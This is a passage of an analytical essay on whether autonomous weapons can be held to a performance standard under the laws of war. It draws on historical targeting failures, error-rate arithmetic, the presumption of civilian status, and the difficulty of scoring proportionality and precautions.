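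Several reviews missed the error. Military reviewers checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database where analysts had entered the same coordinates, so the two were bound to match. The databases also listed the embassy at its old address, four miles away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that no one at three CIA meetings to review the target had questioned how the officer located it. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999) also describes another officer who suspected that it was the wrong building and phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. When he called again on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way, and the people in Naples apparently understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target.

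The bombs hit the building they were aimed at, so a machine with better target recognition would have hit the embassy too. Software that checked the address against a phone book or the diplomatic list might have helped, because both had the embassy in the right place. But an army can use such software just as well under a rule that requires human control.

A very similar failure occurred in 2026 with a Tomahawk, the missile Cummings had used as her example of success. On 28 February one struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. According to American press reports relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026),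 the site had once been military, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 American analysts recorded the change in a system that was not linked to the main database.

Some staff at the American command expected the Maven software to flag outdated intelligence, but its maker, Palantir, said that finding such flaws was not its responsibility. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting platform did issue repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials ignored them to save time. In both accounts, the missile accurately hit the target it was given.

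### The Black Hawks over Iraq

The second of Cummings's cases is more favourable to machines. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. Cummings cites an investigation that counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

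GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, gives the fullest account of the main ones. The crew of a radar plane supervising the area knew the helicopters were there but said nothing about friendly aircraft when the fighter pilots twice reported unknown ones. The pilots also got no consistent reply from the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, for reasons the Air Force never fully explained. Each then flew past the helicopters once, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing their markings. The lead pilot decided they were Hinds. His wingman could not tell but did not say so when asked.

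A better recogniser could well have changed this outcome, because telling a Black Hawk from a Hind is the kind of visual task that engineers can train and test a machine to do. It would still have needed a decent view and a rule against firing at anything it could not identify. The pilots could have applied that rule too. Officials told the GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that there was no need for haste. An officer aboard the radar plane had the authority to stop the attack, but the pilots did not contact him, though their orders required it. The standard therefore depends heavily on whether the machine is compared with these two pilots or with two who follow their orders, since it could easily outperform the first pair and still be worse than the second.

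### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a Toyota in a courtyard in the city. The people who ordered the strike believed the driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The inspector general of the US Air Force, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that it had broken no law, including the law of war. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Acting on intelligence, the team was looking for a white Toyota Corolla. They followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistook his ordinary errands for signs of a plot. They also missed a child who was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch,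 though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

A perfect vehicle recogniser would have confirmed that the car was a white Corolla. The team's main error was misjudging the driver's intent, and a machine's ability to judge intent is much harder to test. Software that detects people might have spotted the child, and two minutes was enough time to call off the strike. This is a good reason to give operators such software, but it does not show that the machine should make the decision.

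The case also exposes a weakness in two of the comparators. Said's finding implies that a machine could kill ten civilians by the same mistake and still meet the legal standard for people. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements and the victims, so a record of past strikes compiled in the first days would have listed it as a success.

### Whether the threshold should rise

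Procedures contributed to all these failures, and armies can improve procedures. Within a day of the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily flying orders. Trabucco and Heller expect machines to get better while the limits of human cognition persist, because correcting one's own biases takes time that soldiers in combat do not have. That may be true of a soldier acting alone, but a pilot who has a list of friendly flights does not need better judgement to avoid shooting at friendly aircraft.

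A fixed threshold gives manufacturers a number to design for, and a drone that misidentifies 3% of civilian vehicles does not become more dangerous when crews cut their own error rate from 5% to 2%. But using the drone instead of the improved crews would cause 10 additional mistakes for every 1,000 civilian vehicles. The drone's own software may even be what improved the crews, since a program that recognises tanks can also advise a person. It would make sense to retest the drone periodically against operators using the best tools in service.

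The threshold should not fall if operators get worse. People who rarely identify targets themselves get out of practice, and an army that relies on drones will have more of them. If its crews had a 6% error rate in a later test, a rule that only required drones to match the crews would accept a new drone with twice the error rate of the present one.

### The approved context

An error rate applies only to conditions like those of the test, so an approval has to list them. For the drone on the road, the list might look like this:

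| Condition | What the army approved | What could take the drone outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Three known models of tank | The enemy brings in a different model |
| Terrain | Ten kilometres of open road | The fighting moves into a village |
| Civilian density | Up to five civilian vehicles an hour | An evacuation begins |
| Weather and light | Daylight, with two kilometres of visibility | Fog or smoke drifts over the road |
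| Enemy deception | The nets and decoys used in the tests | Soldiers disguise tanks as lorries |
| Duration | Two hours per flight | The drone stays up longer than planned |

The time limit exists mainly because the other conditions change. For example, a road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by 3 p.m.

Deception is the hardest condition to specify, since the enemy chooses it after seeing what the weapon does. One interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine catches fewer than half of the targets because they are all under camouflage. Missed tanks can endanger civilians indirectly. If the army responds by adjusting the software to accept vaguer shapes, the software will mistake more lorries for tanks. The old test results then no longer apply, even if the drone is flying over the same road in the same weather.

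### Who decides that conditions still match

The drone's instruments can measure its position, the time and the visibility, and its software can block firing outside set limits. People have to judge the rest, such as whether two buses on the road are ordinary traffic or the start of an evacuation. In practice, the officer who launches the drone would do this with help from intelligence staff, as would whoever has the authority to recall it.

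Testing the drone does not remove the need for this judgement. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, borrows a point that the computer scientist David Parnas made about American missile defence in the 1980s. A program may carry out its specification perfectly, but assessing whether the conditions assumed in the specification hold is a separate task. Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI for decades, adds that opponents in combat work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. She concludes that lawful autonomous weapons are probably not feasible against human targets. A defender of the performance standard can accept her premise and leave the assessment of conditions to an officer.

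Requiring an officer to confirm the approved context brings back much of what supporters of human control want. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) defines that control partly as having enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that an attack is lawful. The officer needs much of the same information to confirm the context, but makes one judgement for a whole flight instead of one for each target, so a single error can affect every attack that follows.

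The officer's mistakes can cancel out the drone's advantage. Suppose the drone's false positive rate is 3% inside its approved context and 20% outside it, and that officers wrongly launch it outside the context on one flight in ten. If it meets the same number of civilian vehicles on every flight, its overall rate is nine-tenths of 3% plus one-tenth of 20%, or 4.7%, barely better than the tired crew's 5%. If officers misjudge the conditions on more than about 12% of flights, the drone does worse than the tired crew, assuming the crew's rate stays the same. The officers may be as tired as the crew, so a realistic test would have to measure their decisions along with the drone's.

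## False positives, false negatives and their unequal costs

A performance standard has to count both false positives, such as mistaking a lorry for a tank, and false negatives, meaning the lawful targets that the weapon fails to recognise. If it counted only false positives, a useless drone that never fired would score better than any crew. Someone also has to decide how many false negatives are as bad as one wrongful attack.

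### The four outcomes

An autonomous weapon can attack a lawful target (a true positive), fail to attack one (a false negative), attack an object that is not a lawful target (a false positive) or leave such an object alone (a true negative). Sensitivity is the share of lawful targets that the weapon attacks. Specificity is the share of all other objects that it leaves alone, so a drone that mistakes 3% of civilian vehicles for lawful targets and attacks them has a specificity of 97% for civilian vehicles.

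Suppose an army tests a machine and a human operator on the same 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets and 950 are civilian. The machine has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, while the operator has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets attacked | 45 | 30 |
| Lawful targets missed | 5 | 20 |
| Civilian objects attacked | 19 | 9.5 |
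| Civilian objects left alone | 931 | 940.5 |
| Accuracy (all correct decisions) | 97.6% | 97.05% |
| Share of attacks that hit lawful targets | 70% | 76% |

(The half object is an average over repeated tests.)

The machine is more accurate overall, but it attacks twice as many civilian objects. Its accuracy is higher because it finds 15 more targets, and hitting a tank counts the same as sparing a lorry. A weapon that never fired would be 95% accurate, because 95% of the objects are civilian.

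A specificity of 98% is less safe than it sounds when civilian objects outnumber targets by 19 to 1. Out of 1,000 objects, 950 are civilian, and the machine wrongly attacks 2% of them, or 19. Those 19 make up 30% of everything it attacks.

The share of attacks that hit lawful targets is the easiest of these figures for outsiders to estimate in a real war, because they can visit the places an army bombed but seldom know which ones it considered and spared. *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, by the law professor Adil Haque in Just Security, cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 airstrikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. That figure does not measure misidentification exactly, since some of the dead were near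 a real target.

The table also assumes that somebody knows the right answer for every object. This is reasonable for tanks and lorries but much less so for people because, as Suchman points out, nobody has a definition of a civilian that engineers could turn into a recognition algorithm. Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. If two officers disagree about whether a man in a test video is a fighter, the machine's score depends on whose answer is counted as correct.

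A false positive is not always unlawful. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an anti-tank weapon that sometimes attacks heavy construction vehicles because they resemble armour to its sensors. An army may still use it lawfully if destroying the enemy's tanks is important enough, no available weapon discriminates better and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Lawfulness also depends on what attackers can reasonably know. In another of Wood's examples, an infantryman clearing a trench may have to recognise that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while a helicopter crew firing at the same trench may not have to. The table would count either attack on the wounded soldier as a false positive.

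### Weighing one error against the other

Suppose a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative. The weighted total of the machine's mistakes is then 19k + 5, and the operator's is 9.5k + 20. The machine's total is lower only if k is below about 1.6, so the operator does better if attacking a civilian object is even twice as bad as missing a target.

If 500 of the 1,000 objects are lawful targets, the same machine makes 10 false positives and misses 50 targets, while the operator makes 5 and misses 200. The machine now does better as long as k is below 30, although neither's error rates have changed. In general, the limit on k is 30 times the ratio of lawful targets to civilian objects, because the machine's sensitivity is 30 percentage points higher than the operator's and its specificity is one point lower. An approved context that doesn't specify this ratio therefore omits a major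 factor in the comparison.

A rule that only requires the machine to match the operator cannot detect when neither should be firing. On the road with 50 targets, holding fire misses all 50 but causes no wrongful attacks. That is better than the operator's performance once k exceeds about 3.2, and better than the machine's once k exceeds about 2.4.

Using accuracy as the pass mark doesn't avoid the choice of k. It sets k at 1, since it counts every mistake equally.

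### How sure the weapon has to be

The same ratio determines when to attack a particular object. Let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target. An attack is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is k(1 − p). Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p. Attacking is the better choice when

k(1 − p) < p, which is the same as p > k/(k + 1).

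If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the weapon should attack whenever the object is more likely than not to be a lawful target. If a false positive is 4 times as bad, the probability that the target is lawful needs to be more than 80%, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than 99%.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reach nearly the same rule by interpreting existing law. They consider an attack justified when the value of the desired military effect, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by its probability. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy whatever it attacks, and destroying a real target is certain to bring the advantage, the probability that the target is real must exceed k/(k + 1), where k is the value of the harm divided by the value of the military effect. They warn against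 applying the formula mechanically and decline to name a threshold because they think k changes with every target. For example, an army may tolerate more doubt about an insurgent commander than about a low-level fighter.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. When the machine in the example classifies an object as a target, it is right 70% of the time on the road with few targets and 98% of the time where half the objects are targets. Software tuned on a test set full of tanks will therefore greatly overestimate how often its target classifications are right on an ordinary road.

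People make a similar mistake. In September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed two houses in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. In 95 minutes of drone video, analysts saw unarmed men opening a gate for cars and took this as a sign that the Islamic State was controlling access. As Haque writes in Just Security, men opening a gate are as consistent with a home as with a headquarters. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases should not change p. If the analysts had put the chance that the houses were military at 30% before watching the video, they should have kept it at 30% afterwards.

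### Moving the threshold

Recognition software usually produces a score, and the weapon attacks when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so the machine's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98% describe only one setting. Suppose that a stricter setting gives it a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%. It then misses 15 targets and attacks about 5 civilian objects. Both numbers are lower than the operator's, so the machine's errors have a lower total cost whatever the value of k.

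But suppose the stricter setting reduces sensitivity to 40%, with the same specificity of 99.5%. On the road with 50 targets, the machine now misses 30. The original setting is best if k is below 1.6, the operator is best between 1.6 and 2.1, and the stricter setting is best above 2.1, so none of the three is best overall. Engineers would plot each system's sensitivity and specificity at every setting as a curve. If two systems' curves cross, neither system is better at every value of k. Operators have thresholds too, and a frightened crew's may be much lower than a calm crew's.

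One way to avoid choosing k is to require the machine to do at least as well as people on both kinds of error. But this would reject a drone that misses slightly more tanks than people do and hits far fewer lorries. A more practical rule would cap the rate of false positives and leave false negatives to the army, which already has strong reason to reduce them. The cap should be strict enough that attacking is better than holding fire, so setting it still requires some view of how bad a wrongful attack is.

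If an officer lowers the threshold after the test, the results are no longer valid, just as they wouldn't be if someone adjusted the drone to find camouflaged tanks. Lowering the threshold would also invalidate test results for software that scores people, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did with suspected militants in Gaza.

### The presumption of civilian status

The law gives some guidance on k. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. Article 52(3) adds a similar presumption that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not in military use. A blurred shape that could be a tank or a lorry does not fit this wording very well, but Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can rule out an attack on other objects too.

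Neither article specifies how much doubt is too much. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s rejected a British and Belgian proposal to maintain the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. They also rejected an Australian one to maintain it until the person's status was otherwise established. They did not settle on a level of certainty, and governments have since interpreted the presumption very differently:

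- The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty, and Spain has a similar standard.
- Britain and France apply the presumption only where "substantial doubt" remains, and say that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation.
- The ICRC lets the required certainty vary with the circumstances, including the urgency and the harm that a mistake would cause.
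- The United States denied until 2023 that customary law contained any such presumption, but now accepts one as the starting point for a commander's judgement.

The American change was controversial. According to the earlier manual, a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argued that the new text could endanger both civilians and troops. Schmitt welcomed the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War site, because American forces may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. In another Articles of War post, Arthur van Coller relays the complaint of another lawyer, Brian Cox, that nobody can sensibly advise an officer to presume civilian status without saying how much certainty overcomes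 the presumption. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan conclude in *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), also on Articles of War, that states generally accept the presumption as customary law, but that what counts as doubt remains unclear.

Cox's complaint applies much more strongly to a machine than to an officer. A person can act on "substantial doubt" without putting a number on it, but software needs a threshold. The strictest reading would stop the drone from ever firing, because a recognition program almost never reports a probability of exactly 100%. A drone that is wrong quite often could meet the most permissive readings. A performance standard would therefore require governments to settle, at least for machines, a question they have avoided since the 1970s.

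One part of the presumption is easy to program. The weapon holds fire if its sensors fail or its software does not recognise an object.

A harder question is whether there should also be a minimum level of certainty, however valuable the target. If striking a suspected headquarters is worth four times as much as the harm from wrongly striking a family home, k is one quarter and the threshold falls to 20%, so an army could bomb a house that is probably a home. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) offers an alternative. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, an attacker must always have a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, based on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against. Above that minimum, the required certainty still rises and falls with the stakes.

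Schmitt may be closer to this than the formula suggests. In 2016 he and two colleagues argued that the presumption applies whenever the preponderance of the evidence points to civilian status, or the officer is not fairly confident that the target is lawful. That would rule out the attack at 20%. Even the more permissive side in this dispute has accepted a minimum of roughly even odds, so programming any weapon to attack below 50% would be very hard to defend.

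### Who should set k

Haque's main reason for putting k above 1 is that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone dangerous who may then kill. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that a preponderance of the evidence is enough, and that requiring more because killing is worse than letting die counts that difference twice. It also gives the difference little weight where soldiers have special duties to protect one another. If that is right, k is close to 1 and the machine in the first example passes, whereas on Haque's view it probably fails, at least at its original setting.

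Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. On this view, ten wrongful attacks made with 60% confidence that the target was legitimate would be worse than ten made with 95% confidence, although a table of errors would show ten false positives in both cases. Recording the weapon's confidence at each mistake during testing would at least show the difference.

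The value of k also depends on what happens to the targets the weapon misses. A missed tank may kill a platoon an hour later, or it may be out of fuel and harm nobody, so it would be a mistake to assume that every false negative leads to a death or that none does. Haque would require the highest certainty before soldiers attack three armed men who pose no immediate threat, less if the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, and least if they seem about to attack many more.

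Many false negatives are also temporary. The derivation of k/(k + 1) treats holding fire as final, but a drone can often circle and look again. Suppose a wrongful attack is 4 times as bad as losing a tank for good, and there is an 80% chance of finding the tank again and identifying it with certainty. The expected loss from holding fire is then a fifth of what it would be if the tank were lost for good, so the threshold for attacking immediately rises from 80% to about 95%. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also favours looking again. Just Security notes that, in the Razzo case, the coalition's report gave no sign that waiting would have endangered troops or let anyone escape.

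The usual reason for accepting more doubt about a target is danger to the attacker's own forces. The 2023 American manual includes this danger among the relevant circumstances, along with the risk to civilians and the military advantage. A soldier who waits to be certain that an approaching man is armed may be killed first. A drone does not need to protect itself, so a standard that only required it to match soldiers in danger would allow it the same mistakes without the danger that excuses those mistakes. The argument is weaker when the drone is guarding a convoy, because people will die if it waits too long.

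Schmitt and Thurnher write that people have to set the threshold during development or before a mission, and could perhaps adjust it remotely during one. They expect that future weapons may adjust it themselves within rules set in advance, accepting more doubt about vehicles moving towards friendly troops. Each of these arrangements gives the choice to someone on the attacking side. This is a serious problem because the civilians who suffer from false positives usually live in another country, while the soldiers who suffer from false negatives have the support of commanders and voters. In a joint paper, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale proposes that military judgements about acceptable risk should treat all non-combatants as morally equal. Applied to the threshold, that would presumably stop a government from using a lower k for foreign civilians than for its own.

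Setting the weights by formula would not make them neutral. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose weighting each ethical consideration by how much it varies across simulated scenarios. Casualties that were high in every scenario would then get less weight, because they would not help to distinguish between the options. This makes some sense for choosing between plans, and the method leaves the final choice to a commander, but it makes no sense for deciding whether to attack at all, because civilian deaths do not matter less when every option causes many of them.

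The best arrangement is probably for a government to set a minimum k publicly, or for states to agree on one, and to let commanders demand more certainty but not less. Commanders know the battle best, but they also benefit from attacking. Engineers should not choose k, although they will by default if nobody gives them a number.

### The same mistake across a fleet

All the rates so far are averages, so they don't show which civilians bear the errors. Suppose the machine's 19 false positives are all excavators of one model, which it mistakes for tanks every time. Its specificity is still 98%, but anyone who drives that model past it will be attacked. If the army moves the drone to a road beside a quarry, where these excavators make up a tenth of civilian traffic, its false positive rate rises from 2% to 10% without any change in the software.

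Copies of the same software also fail together. Suppose 100 crews watch 100 roads, each with a 2% chance of a wrongful attack on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about two crews go wrong on an average day, and ten almost never do. Suppose instead that 100 identical drones watch the roads, and they work perfectly on 98% of days but all fail on the other 2%, when a certain kind of haze makes lorries look like tanks. The average is still two wrongful attacks a day, but whenever the drones fail, all 100 attacks happen on the same day. A test that included no such day would find no errors.

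CNAS (2017), an American think tank, reports that the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These false positives killed people on the army's own side. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the Tornado failure occurred in a single battery, whereas a comparable failure today would affect every unit running the same AI model.

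A second opinion is less useful when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 2% of civilian objects and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.04% of them, but two drones that make the same mistakes will both approve the full 2%. People's errors are not fully independent either, as the failed reviews before the Belgrade embassy bombing showed. But a person checking a drone's choice is likely to make different mistakes from the drone, which is a reason for human review even if people are no more accurate.

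One advantage of shared software is that once engineers find the excavator problem, they can correct it in every drone at once, while an army would have to retrain its crews one by one. Sensor-based weapons also tend to fail in predictable ways, as Wood points out, so a commander who knows about the excavators can keep the drones away from the quarry.

A performance standard could take account of all this by setting a ceiling for each common type of civilian object as well as for the average. It could also limit how many weapons run the same version until that version has some record in use, and require the army to ground all of them after an unexplained wrongful attack. Grounding them in the middle of a war would weaken the army. The article in Small Wars Journal treats such a pause in a fast-moving conflict with an equal opponent as a strategic defeat. A commander whose air defence or front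 line depends on the fleet will therefore be under great pressure to describe the first wrongful attack as an isolated error.

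## Whether accuracy scores can cover proportionality and precautions

The error rates discussed so far concern only distinction. A drone that never mistakes a lorry for a tank could still break the law by destroying a tank beside a bus full of civilians, or by using a large warhead when a small one would have been enough. A performance standard that replaces a person's decision to attack therefore has to cover proportionality and precautions as well.

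### Estimating civilian harm

Expected civilian harm, one side of the proportionality test, can be measured, at least in part. The American military already has a procedure for this, the collateral damage estimation methodology. As Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, analysts estimate the number of civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why a machine could not do the same calculation.

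A test could score such estimates, but only over many cases. If the machine predicts five deaths and fifteen people die, its estimate may still have been reasonable, but a good estimator should be right on average. If it gives each of 200 buildings a 10% chance of being occupied, about 20 should be occupied. An army can check this by watching the buildings. Checking predicted deaths is harder because it requires honest counts after real strikes, and the coalition in Iraq acknowledged only a small fraction of the strikes that killed civilians.

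Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) objects that the machine must first determine the status of everyone near the target. This is correct, and errors in distinction therefore carry over into its estimate of civilian deaths. A machine that mistakes eight civilians beside a command post for soldiers will predict no civilian deaths, so examiners would have to test distinction and estimation together.

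### Military advantage

No sensor can measure military advantage, which depends on the rest of the battle. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an attack on a command post gains much less once the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. The building and the people around it may look the same as before.

The military advantage also depends on the commander's plan, which can change while the weapon is in the air. A tank covering a bridge matters a great deal if a brigade intends to cross there, but hardly matters an hour later if the brigade has taken another route. Headquarters could send updates to the weapon, but no plan includes a figure for how many civilian lives each tank is worth. Schmitt and Thurnher expect future weapons to use visible clues, such as whether the tank is heading towards the front or is part of a large group, but a tank heading towards the front may still be going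 somewhere that no longer matters.

### Whether there is a correct answer

To score a machine, examiners need to know the right answer. They can check whether an object is a tank by inspecting it, but they have to ask experts whether an attack is proportionate.

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether experts agree on how much harm to civilians is legitimate. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they put two wartime scenarios to 289 academics in the law and ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. The academics and officers understood the principle of proportionality and, unlike the public, responded to the facts that ought to matter. But their answers did not converge to any reasonable degree, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan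 said that nobody could supply the coefficient needed to convert military value into a permitted number of deaths.

Politics may be part of the reason. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a study of 331 legal experts who judged targeted killings, found that their answers reflected their policy preferences as well as the relevant facts. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the 2020 experiment, casts doubt on whether experts can offer any practical guidance and suggests approaching the principle through virtue ethics. That approach would not produce answers that examiners could score.

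Some proportionality cases are clear enough to test. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the same way, but expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases. For example, an army obviously may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not rule out an attack on an ammunition dump. A test could include hundreds of such cases, and a machine that failed them would be unfit for use. Passing would reveal little about how the machine would judge close cases, on which the examiners would disagree.

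Examiners could instead accept any answer within the range of human opinion. Suppose ten officers are asked how many civilian deaths destroying a certain headquarters would justify, and their answers range from 0 to 40. A machine that answers 2 and one that answers 35 would both pass. Using the officers' median as the standard would exclude the extremes, but the median would depend on which army the officers came from.

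The disagreement is also an argument against relying on people, because it makes civilians' safety depend partly on which officer is on duty. A machine would at least apply the same number every time, and a government could publish it, but the number might still be much too high. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that artificial intelligence is making the vaguer rules of targeting more mechanical and objective in this way. The risk is that officers will treat a number an engineer needed as if it came from the law.

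### Attempts to supply the numbers

Researchers who want to test machines on proportionality have had to choose numerical thresholds for acceptable harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models choose targets, bases its thresholds for civilian harm on military practice. A model's score on that part of the test therefore shows how closely it follows what armies already do, which may be too permissive. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), a simulated officer and an AI assistant spend an hour weighing the suppression of an air-defence network against outages in civilian fibre cables. At first they reach a "lawful" balance, meaning that outages stay below a threshold that no treaty contains, but this balance proves fragile when uncertainty is high.

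Akay and colleagues tried to derive the weights from simulation data. In their July 2025 paper, an autonomous weapon supports a patrol as enemy armour approaches. They compare two scenarios on force protection, which stands in for military advantage, and proportionality. Higher values of either favour an attack. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. Each scenario's total is a weighted average of the two, so scenario 1 scores higher only if force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight.

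| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only, entropy | 54% | 46% | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Data only, difference in entropy | 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Data and one expert's estimates | 7% | 93% | 4.77 | 9.86 |

Using the weapon is more favourable where the total is higher, so adding a human reverses the ranking. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement matters and should come before the simulation runs.

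The mathematics supports this conclusion less strongly than the table suggests. All three methods start from how widely each attribute's values vary within each scenario. Scenario 1 accounts for 74% of the variance in force protection, and scenario 2 for 80% of the variance in proportionality. The first method gives more weight to the attribute whose variance is split more evenly between the scenarios, as measured by entropy. But the paper's stated aim is to give less weight to an attribute whose variance is similar across scenarios, so the formula does the opposite. If the weights are instead proportional to one minus the entropy in bits, force protection gets about 38% and scenario 2 wins by roughly 9.2 to 8.2, without any human input. The second method always produces equal weights when there are only two attributes.

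The method also uses the expert's judgment oddly. The expert supplied a percentage split for each attribute, and the method gives more weight to attributes on which the expert and the simulation differ more. For proportionality, the expert put 90% in scenario 2 where the simulation had 80%, and this gap raised proportionality's weight to 93%. If the expert had agreed exactly with the simulation, proportionality would have received no weight.

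Better formulas would still leave the main problem unsolved, because the study assumes that someone has already found acceptable measures for the ethical attributes. Its 1,200 values come from a statistical distribution used in place of a simulation, and the weapon in the example detects no civilians, so the example does not test proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher would also object to using force protection as a proxy for military advantage, because they treat the safety of the attacker's own forces as a matter for precautions. Counting it as an advantage could make more civilian deaths acceptable. Akay and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an autonomous system could use their method to decide whether to fire, with or without a human's estimates. That would be a serious mistake because the ranking depends so heavily on the choice of formula.

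### Precautions, one at a time

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, responds to the experts' disagreement by proposing a focus on what an army does before an attack and how it investigates afterwards. Precautions are easier to test than proportionality because they are largely things an attacker does or fails to do.

Trials can test part of the duty to verify targets. They can show whether the drone uses all its sensors and looks again when the first view is unclear. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the duty also covers using outside help, such as sending another drone ahead to locate the enemy, unless that drone would be at too much risk or has more important work elsewhere. A trial that examines only the weapon cannot score the use of outside help.

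NATO's attack near Djakovica in Kosovo on 14 April 1999 involved both kinds of question. Its aircraft bombed vehicles carrying refugees, killing about 70 to 75 people. The pilots, looking with the naked eye from around 15,000 feet, thought the vehicles were military, although NATO later said that they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. Software analysing the video might well have issued a warning, and a test could have measured how reliably it did so. Whether to fly lower, within reach of Yugoslav air defences, was a judgement about risk to the crew. An army should be much more willing to fly a drone that low.

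Software can choose the means of attack once somebody has listed the options. Given a tank, two warheads and a row of houses, it can find the warhead that destroys the tank with the least expected harm. The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of target. In one of Schmitt and Thurnher's examples, an army that wants to disrupt enemy command by cutting the power must attack transmission lines instead of substations if that would work as well and endanger fewer civilians. Somebody who knows the plan has to judge whether it would work as well. Many of these choices are also made before launch, after which a drone with a single warhead can only choose when and from where to strike.

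Warnings usually come from a headquarters, but a drone could broadcast one, and examiners could check whether people nearby heard and understood it. However, the law requires a warning only if circumstances permit. NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade on 23 April 1999 and killed between 10 and 17 people. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that a specific warning would have endangered the pilots, yet Western journalists had apparently heard enough to stay away. The ICTY committee found the evidence on the warning somewhat contradictory. If a weapon has no crew, pilots' safety can't excuse the lack of a warning, though a warning may still let a mobile target escape.

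Cancellation is well suited to testing. Examiners can send the weapon towards a derelict tank, drive an empty bus into the area and record how often and how quickly the weapon breaks off. This works if the weapon must break off for any bus, but if it must do so only when the expected harm becomes excessive, examiners again need an answer that experts may not agree on.

### Surrender and the wounded

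A weapon has to recognise soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded in order to spare them. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic argued in 2021 that doing so may require reading a person's face, voice and body language and knowing the local culture.

A judgement about surrender can at least be marked right or wrong, because the person either means to give up or does not. An army could film soldiers acting out surrenders and test the software on the films, but the score would depend on how realistic the acting was, and frightened people do things that actors do not think of. A man may raise only one arm because the other is broken, or crawl towards the drone because he cannot hear it. Enemy soldiers will also learn which gestures make the drone hold fire and use them to escape, which will tempt the army to make the software require clearer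 signs of surrender.

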